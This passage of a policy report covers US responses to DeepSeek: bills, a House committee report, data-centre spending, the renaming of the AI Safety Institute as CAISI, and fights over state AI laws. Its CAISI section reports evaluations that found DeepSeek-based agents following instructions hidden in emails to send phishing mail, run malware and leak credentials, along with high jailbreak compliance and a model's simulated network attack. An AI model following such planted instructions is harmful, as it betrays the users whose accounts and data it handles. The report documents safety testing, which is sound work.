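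Moolenaar's bill covers more products than the device bill but requires less of agencies. Agency heads must "review and consider" removing the listed AI, and may keep it for research, testing, counterterrorism or critical work. In October 2026, Moolenaar welcomed a Homeland Security order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. He said his bill would go further by "banning all foreign adversary AI models", according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The text introduced in 2025 would not guarantee such a ban.

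| Bill | Introduced in 2025 | Lead sponsors | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321 (decoupling) | 29 January | Hawley (R) | Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2026 |
| H.R. 1121 (devices) | 7 February | Gottheimer (D), LaHood (R) | House Oversight Committee, July 2026 |
| S. 765 (devices) | 27 February | Rosen (D), Husted (R), Ricketts (R) | Senate Homeland Security Committee, June 2026 |
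| H.R. 4142 (adversarial AI) | 25 June | Moolenaar (R) | House Oversight Committee, September 2026 |
| S. 2177 (adversarial AI) | 25 June | Scott (R), Peters (D) | Senate Homeland Security Committee, September 2026 |

PolicySoup recorded no action on any of the five bills beyond referral to a committee, the first step after introduction. The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Rosen and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a bill in May 2025 that would have barred federal contractors from using DeepSeek on government work, according to Cassidy's office.

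Parts of these proposals became law in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or companies in the same four countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Another section requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence systems. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the law, the Defense Department had 30 days to remove the banned AI, and its contractors may not use it on defence contracts.

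The defence ban depends on who developed the AI, so it covers downloaded weights as well as the app. It also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, according to the law firm Freshfields in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026). Freshfields traced the approach to a 2019 defence act that banned equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The law names High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund, because of DeepSeek. This is one of the clearest legal effects of V3 and R1, though Congress would probably have eventually restricted Chinese AI in military systems without them.

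### The Select Committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee also cited corporate filings that it alleged tied DeepSeek to state-linked hardware distributors and a Chinese research institute.

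DeepSeek's privacy policy says it stores user data in China. The House Select Committee's report noted that DeepSeek sent data there "by its own admission", in a passage quoted in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. Yet in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee accused the company of sending the data "covertly".

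Feroot, a Canadian security firm, found obscured code in DeepSeek's login page that linked to the systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Wiley Rein said Feroot had discovered data being transmitted. However, when the Associated Press first reported the finding in February, neither Feroot nor outside researchers had seen data go to China Mobile in test logins from North America, though they could not rule it out for other users. Chinese law gives officials ways to demand the data, which is reason enough to keep government work off the app, but it does not prove that they have read Americans' chats.

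The report found that the chatbot altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The press release gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", without limiting it to those topics. According to Taiwan News, the evidence included comparisons with ChatGPT and Claude, and screenshots from *Wired* in which the chatbot declined to discuss Taiwan and offered to talk about mathematics instead. Critics had little reason to contest the basic finding, since Chinese law requires such censorship.

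The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's outputs resembled its own in their "reasoning structures and phrase patterns", as Amalia Huot-Marchand (2025) reported in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The committee also accused DeepSeek staff of buying accounts under false pretences. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because people post ChatGPT's answers online and any company that trains on web pages will collect some of them. False accounts would be stronger evidence of intent, though breaking OpenAI's terms of use is not automatically a crime. The Republican press release stated that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material, while the Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) called it likely.

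The committee's evidence of lawbreaking was weakest on chips. It relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the H100, H800 and A100. The report described tens of thousands of these as "currently restricted". But DeepSeek could have bought its A100s and H800s before the rules covered them, and the new licence requirement for the H20 had become public only the day before the report came out. Only the H100 had never been legal to sell to China, so if the estimate is right, about a sixth of the chips must have arrived illegally. SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources for the estimate.

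The committee recommended wider export controls, more money for BIS and rewards for people who report violations. It gave Nvidia until 30 April to hand over customer lists and its communications with DeepSeek. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". DeepSeek did not respond to Huot-Marchand's requests for comment.

### Thierer and Allen at the House Science hearing

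Eight days before the report appeared, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Its witnesses warned against dismissing Chinese advances as imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). They disagreed about whether the United States could slow those advances.

Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that "traditional containment strategies won't work". He cited new models from Alibaba and Tencent and an AI agent called Manus, all released within two months of R1. He argued that if America could not hold China back, it had to move faster. His eight proposals included support for open-source AI, more energy, skilled immigration and a federal law to override or suspend almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He attached an essay from early February that criticised Western governments for pursuing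 AI safety treaties that would "tie the hands" of their own countries while China raced ahead.

In his testimony, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, Gregory Allen of CSIS blamed Washington's handling of the export controls. Former officials told him that the Biden administration knew by December 2022 that the H800 undermined its policy, yet it waited until October 2023 to act. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China in the year to that October. Industry sources told him that smugglers were moving H100s on a large scale by early 2024. Allen thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 on H800s, as it claimed, since many of its methods suit chips with slow connections, but this did not show what other chips the company owned. He asked Congress to give BIS more money, skilled staff and better technology.

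The quick run of Chinese releases fits either explanation. Chinese companies could still buy H20s when those models came out, so Thierer's examples do not show what a tighter ban would have done. Allen's account explains the timing better, but it also includes evidence that enforcement is hard. Two Chinese firms legally bought American chipmaking tools, saying they would make only older kinds of chip, then sold the tools to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC expected to use them to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for millions of Huawei AI chips a year if it made nothing else. A ban on Nvidia's sales will matter less as China becomes able to make more of its own chips.

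Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, rejected the idea of a cold war over AI, arguing that people shut out of one method find cheaper and better ones. She called for openness instead, and said American companies also collected users' data without explaining what they did with it.

Members of Congress who wanted to be tough on China could support both Thierer's programme and Allen's. None of Thierer's eight proposals concerned chip exports, and Allen's request for a stronger BIS would not have prevented new power stations or cuts to domestic AI rules. Neither man gave AI safety as much weight as countering China, and Thierer treated international safety agreements as an obstacle.

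## Infrastructure pledges presented as an answer to China

The largest American plans for AI data centres predated the market reaction to DeepSeek on 27 January 2025. Microsoft published its plan on 3 January, Biden signed an order on data centres on 14 January, Trump announced Stargate on 21 January, and Meta gave its spending figure for the year on 24 January. DeepSeek therefore cannot explain these plans, though it could still affect how companies and officials defended them and what they added later.

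### The plans of January 2025

Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the fiscal year ending June 2025, more than half of it in the United States, according to its post *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). GeekWire noted that the figure was not very surprising, because Microsoft's capital spending had already reached $20 billion in the first quarter of that fiscal year. In the post, Microsoft also described the United States and China as racing to spread their technology abroad.

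Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. The centres were meant to be running by the end of 2027. Companies had to pay for construction and supply new clean electricity to match. The order justified the programme partly by citing "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead".

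Stargate was much bigger. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its initial equity investors were OpenAI itself, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

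Construction had begun in Texas, but the partners were still finalising their agreements, and the announcement did not say how much each would contribute. Verdict reported that they were looking for more investors. Elon Musk attacked the project's financing, and Nadella, asked about the row, replied, "all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion", according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). The $500 billion was thus a private target not backed by published contracts, and Trump's announcement gave it political support but no federal money.

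### How companies and officials used DeepSeek

In the two weeks after the share fall, analysts asked technology chief executives about DeepSeek on earnings calls. On Microsoft's call on 29 January, Nadella said that DeepSeek had "some real innovations" and that when prices fall "people can consume more", repeating the Jevons argument. On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* on 4 February, Sundar Pichai praised DeepSeek's "tremendous team" and said lower costs would "make more use cases feasible". GeekWire reported that Andy Jassy of Amazon also expected cheaper AI to raise total spending on technology.

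Neither Nadella nor Pichai presented data centres as a way to beat China when answering these questions. Mark Zuckerberg came closer on Meta's call of 29 January, when he named DeepSeek, predicted that the world would settle on one open-source standard for AI and said "it's important that it's an American standard". But he was arguing for releasing open models. When an analyst asked what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, Zuckerberg said it was too early to have a strong opinion, though he would bet on large-scale infrastructure being "a major advantage".

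Trump made the connection to China more directly in his Miami speech on 27 January, when he followed his comments on DeepSeek with a promise to "unleash" American technology companies and "dominate the future like never before". The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* quoted the promise and argued that technology executives had a financial interest in such language. Its best example, a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War", predates the DeepSeek shock. Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts, ran it on the day of Trump's inauguration.

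By May, the argument about rivalry with China no longer depended on DeepSeek. Ted Cruz did not mention it in his opening statement at a Senate hearing on 8 May. He began by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*), then cited more than $1 trillion of new AI projects that year, including Stargate, as evidence that Trump's approach was working.

In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written statement for the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive wrote, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," and argued that American-led AI should prevail over "an authoritarian one". He did not name DeepSeek or China in the statement. He also told the senators that "lower prices lead to much more use", the same Jevons argument that had reassured investors three months earlier.

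It was journalists who named DeepSeek. A report by the news agency AFP, published in Dawn as *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025), presented the committee's wish to cut AI regulation as following DeepSeek's success. Cruz had been attacking Biden's AI rules since before that success.

### Federal permits, land and money

On the day of the share fall, Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted that DeepSeek would probably lead to more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure, Meyer reported. But in 2025 companies mostly got faster permits, access to land and lower taxes.

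On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which sped up environmental reviews for data centres and revoked Biden's order. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), projects could qualify for help if they involved an investment above $500 million, had an electrical load above 100 megawatts, or were important to national security. The order covers data centres, power lines and other supporting equipment. It does not mention DeepSeek or China, and its stated method is "easing Federal regulatory burdens", as quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*.

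The order also directs the Commerce Secretary to start an initiative offering loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). But it sets no amount, and a president cannot create a new fund without Congress. The tax law Trump signed on 4 July was probably worth more to the companies. It lets them deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. Congress was restoring a break from Trump's 2017 tax law, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have been the reason.

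In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its federal sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited companies to build data centres and power plants there at their own expense. Biden's order had envisaged something similar. The main difference was that Trump dropped the requirement for new clean power. He had campaigned on fossil fuels long before R1.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal electricity regulator to consider rules for connecting large users to the grid faster. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the Energy Department to link its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The programme is meant for science and does not pay for the commercial data centres in the Stargate plan.

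### Company spending from 2024 to 2026

The biggest sums came from private companies. The table shows their capital expenditure on buildings and equipment of all kinds, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial years end in June, and its $80 billion plan covered only AI data centres. Amazon's totals include warehouses. Figures without a named source in the text come from the companies' results and forecasts.

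| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 before 27 January | First guidance after 27 January | Spent in 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 56 | 80 | Next two quarters similar to the last | 88 | 72 spent in the first half |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 planned |
| Alphabet | 53 | An increase, no figure | 75 | 91 | 175–185 planned |
| Amazon | 78 | An increase, no figure | Over 100 | 128 | About 200 planned |

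The 2026 plans are those the companies first announced, in January and February of that year. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion, more than three times what it had spent in 2024.

Meta and Microsoft provide the clearest test of the immediate effect on spending, because both had published figures before share prices fell. Meta repeated its spending range two days after the fall. Microsoft had spent about $23 billion in the quarter to December and told investors to expect similar spending in each of the next two quarters, which would bring the fiscal year's total to about $88 billion. Its actual spending for the year was almost exactly that amount.

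Alphabet's $75 billion exceeded the roughly $58 billion Wall Street had expected, according to Computing's *Alphabet’s $75 billion AI bet spooks investors as cloud growth slows*, which makes it look more like a reaction. But the $58 billion was an analysts' estimate, not an earlier company plan. Alphabet had told investors the previous autumn that spending would rise, and its finance chief said on the February call that the company had ended 2024 with more demand for cloud services than it could meet.

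The larger revisions came later, too late to be good evidence of a response to DeepSeek. In 2025, Meta spent about a tenth more than the top of its January range, Alphabet about a fifth more than its February figure, and Amazon more than a quarter more than its own. Microsoft had told investors in January 2025 that its spending would grow more slowly in the next fiscal year. But in the first half of that fiscal year, it spent about 70% more than in the same period a year earlier, compared with growth of 58% in the whole previous fiscal year.

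### Would low-cost models make the data centres wasteful?

An analyst at the research firm Emarketer wrote on 29 January that DeepSeek might make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary", as Fortune reported. Chatham House said Stargate already risked "appearing disconnected from reality". Friedman, the former Alibaba engineer, told Meyer that the government should support smaller companies and universities, because leading research now seemed to depend less on enormous clusters of chips.

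Executives replied that companies also use chips to run models after training them. Zuckerberg said Meta had to serve billions of people, however cheaply it trained a model, and that reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing power on each one. Pichai said running models had taken up a growing share of Alphabet's spending for three years, and that reasoning models would speed up the trend.

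The numbers for V3 support this reply. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training. V3's training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so running the model uses as much computation as training it did after about

3 × 14.8 trillion = 44 trillion tokens

If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, which a few answers from a reasoning model can easily consume, they would use a trillion tokens a day. Within about six weeks, serving them would have taken as much computation as the training run. A popular model can therefore need far more chips than one would expect from its training cost.

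That does not determine how many data centres to build. Running models is also getting cheaper. Nadella spoke of tenfold improvements per cycle from software alone, and Altman said the price of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year. Spending on the scale of Stargate makes sense only if use grows faster than that, or if customers keep moving to more demanding models. Zuckerberg admitted on the call that Meta might "learn otherwise".

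The risk also depends on what a data center is built for. A cluster designed for one huge training run may be worth less if training becomes cheap. Nadella stressed that Microsoft was instead building capacity it could switch between training, running models and ordinary cloud services. At the May hearing, Altman said Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, would be the largest AI training facility in the world.

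### What had been built by late 2026

The first buildings at Abilene began operating in September 2025, the same month OpenAI announced five more sites. A year later, the Abilene campus was the largest part of $89.5 billion of data-centre construction under way in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

Much of the rest was still under construction or only contracted. Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas, was well advanced in October 2026, and the following month its power supplier received a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, as Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028. In August 2026 OpenAI leased another campus, planned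 at 10 gigawatts, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

The sites have different owners. Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier, Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site, and a SoftBank company is the landlord of the 10-gigawatt campus. It is hard to say how much of the $500 billion has been spent, because the costs are split among several companies and some of the deals are multi-year leases. Stargate is now under construction, but the original total is still a target.

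Local opposition grew as more data centres were built. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The share who told the Pew Research Center that data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. On 2 November, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* that the company was considering a friendlier name for them.

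Local votes on data centres that November mostly went against the industry. On 18 November, AIAIAI.FYI listed eight data-centre projects as contested, blocked or cancelled after local people or courts opposed them.

Texas had already halted approvals of data-centre gas plants for two months that autumn, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards. Trump's July 2025 order offers companies little help against such decisions because it speeds up federal permits, while local governments generally control zoning and the state of Texas approved Frontier's gas engines.

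## AI safety bodies and international talks in 2025

Political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. The first summit in the series was held in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety. Chatham House noted before the Paris summit that safety was no longer the sole focus. France had widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and public services in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

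### The Paris summit

Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. He also complained about the cost of complying with the European Union's content and privacy laws. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated Europe as his main target.

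None of these arguments depended on China catching up. Vance said that America led in AI and had every component it needed, from chip design to applications. He named neither DeepSeek nor China, though he warned against "cheap tech" that authoritarian governments subsidise and export. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, but he added that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", which describes a free Chinese chatbot better than it describes either example. If he had DeepSeek in mind, he was using it to persuade other countries to buy American technology, which was separate from his case against safety rules.

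The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement, which the Internet Governance Project summarised as a call for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. Washington gave no formal reason at the time, so Vance's speech is the best guide to why it refused.

Britain also refused to sign, for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Neither government cited DeepSeek in explaining its refusal. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

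### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The future of the US AI Safety Institute had been in doubt since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tested new models under voluntary agreements with developers. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris AI summit included none of the institute's staff, and Chatham House thought the administration might shut it down.

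On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute a new list of tasks and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security."

The old institute had described its field as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. CAISI's new task list omits the last two and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The voluntary agreements and testing continued, and the institute remained within NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would give more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety.

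The Commerce Department also added to CAISI's work, telling it to assess "adversary AI systems", how widely people use foreign AI, and whether such systems contain backdoors. CAISI was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which Vance had complained about in Paris.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. On testing for dangerous abilities, the advocacy group's reading is closer to the text. Carvao is right about public risks unrelated to weapons or hacking,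 because no task on the new list covers them.

Lutnick did not mention DeepSeek, and Republicans had made his complaint about censorship and regulation before R1. But DeepSeek probably helped to shape the part of the mission that deals with foreign AI, though no official document confirms it. In April, at the House Science hearing on DeepSeek, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress had pointed out that almost all the people who build and stress-test the most capable models work outside government. He suggested that NIST could create a suitable team, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute. By June, Congress had spent four months asking what was inside a Chinese model that Americans were downloading.

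### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan ordered such studies. It tested DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and the newer V3.1, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

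The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of these models each solved on some of the capability tests, using figures CAISI published in December 2025.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
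| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". This was fair for hacking, but in science and mathematics V3.1 beat Opus 4 and gpt-oss and was behind only GPT-5. CAISI wrote in its summary that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. That is a relative difference, and the gap on SWE-Bench Verified was 12 percentage points.

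CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. The comparison used only one American model, GPT-5-mini, which cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. It measured what users pay to complete tasks, so it neither supports nor contradicts the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3.

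The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

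Jailbreaking means phrasing a request so that a model answers something it has been trained to refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

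Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". He objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, and that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. He also accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app and a downloaded copy of its model. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has an interest in the argument.

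Hartford's point about open models has some merit. CAISI included only one American open model, gpt-oss, which is too few to tell whether the weakness came from being Chinese, from being open or from DeepSeek spending less on safety training. He was also right that the evaluation gave no evidence of backdoors. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its security results apply to the model wherever it runs but don't show what DeepSeek does with data from its app.

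The hijacking result matters more for policy than the jailbreaking result. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, however well it resists jailbreaking. But a company that gives an agent access to its email depends on the agent to ignore strangers' instructions.

NIST said that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and presented the evaluation partly as a warning to developers. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood used the evaluation to argue for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

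### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI went on to test other companies' models. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% in English. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

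DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

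In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 matched American models only two months old. The two models in CAISI's table were also close on public science and mathematics tests. But V4 fell well behind on tests it could not have seen in training, scoring 44% to the other model's 78% on a private software benchmark and 46% to its 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. These results are a good answer to Hartford's complaint about private tests, since developers can tune a model to public ones. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance.

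The 2025 finding on cost no longer held for V4, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which is some evidence that the center was not simply producing results to suit Lutnick.

The security gap narrowed as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese company's open-weight model. Compared with closed American models, though, it failed sooner under attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for it, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models was therefore not inevitable in Chinese or open models.

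Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, were still working together on tests. The international network of safety institutes also continued, but "measurement, evaluation and science" replaced "safety" in its name.

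By then CAISI's position was less secure. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI, which was founded to study AI safety, continue publishing, and praised its public work on Chinese models, particularly on DeepSeek's security flaws. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared after his letter.

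### The fight over state AI laws

With no general federal law on AI, states had begun writing their own. At the April hearing on DeepSeek, Thierer had asked Congress to override or suspend the state laws. On 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters said companies could not stay ahead of China while following up to 50 sets of rules.

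Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where he tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI. He briefly agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Blackburn withdrew, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the ban once he had lost. Even so, the Republican majority had not stayed united behind the ban, despite the China argument.

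Some people who accepted the concern about China still opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times in June that he sympathised with worries about competition but thought the ban was too blunt without a federal standard to replace the state laws. He proposed requiring developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in July that competing with China did not mean becoming like China by threatening states' rights.

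In November, Trump again called for a single federal standard, writing on social media that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence act. The act did bar DeepSeek from military systems, a measure both parties found much easier to support.

On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order also called for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so its effect depended on whether courts struck the laws down, states changed them to keep the grants, or Congress passed the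 bill.

The order describes a race "with adversaries for supremacy" but does not name DeepSeek. By then, the argument about competition with China no longer depended on any particular Chinese model. Trump also applied that argument inconsistently. On 8 December, the day he announced that the order was coming, he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. For anyone mainly worried about China catching up, those sales would have been a more direct concern than state laws on chatbots.

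### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The government talks on AI that Biden and Xi had started did not resume in 2025. They are best described as having lapsed, since neither side announced that it was ending them or refusing a second meeting. The lapse began before DeepSeek's breakthrough, as no second meeting took place in the eight months between the Geneva session of May 2024 and Biden's departure. American and Chinese officials met several times in 2025, but to negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and export controls.

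The two governments also diverged on international rules. In July, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He was objecting to global governance in general, much as Vance had in Paris.

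Yujia He, a scholar who studied the administration's response to DeepSeek, found that its cuts to the National Science Foundation were at odds with its talk of American leadership. She thought the cuts could damage research and international cooperation on AI.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese government's account, Xi named AI as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's summary of their agreements covered fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and tariffs, but included no commitment on AI. Trump told reporters they had discussed chips, which he treated as a trade matter. The two leaders set no date for new talks on AI safety, and the subject was left until 2026.

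## Company lobbying and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI plan. On 6 February, ten days after Nvidia's shares fell, they used the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) to ask the public for ideas. The notice listed about 20 possible subjects, including chips, energy, open-source models, intellectual property and export controls.

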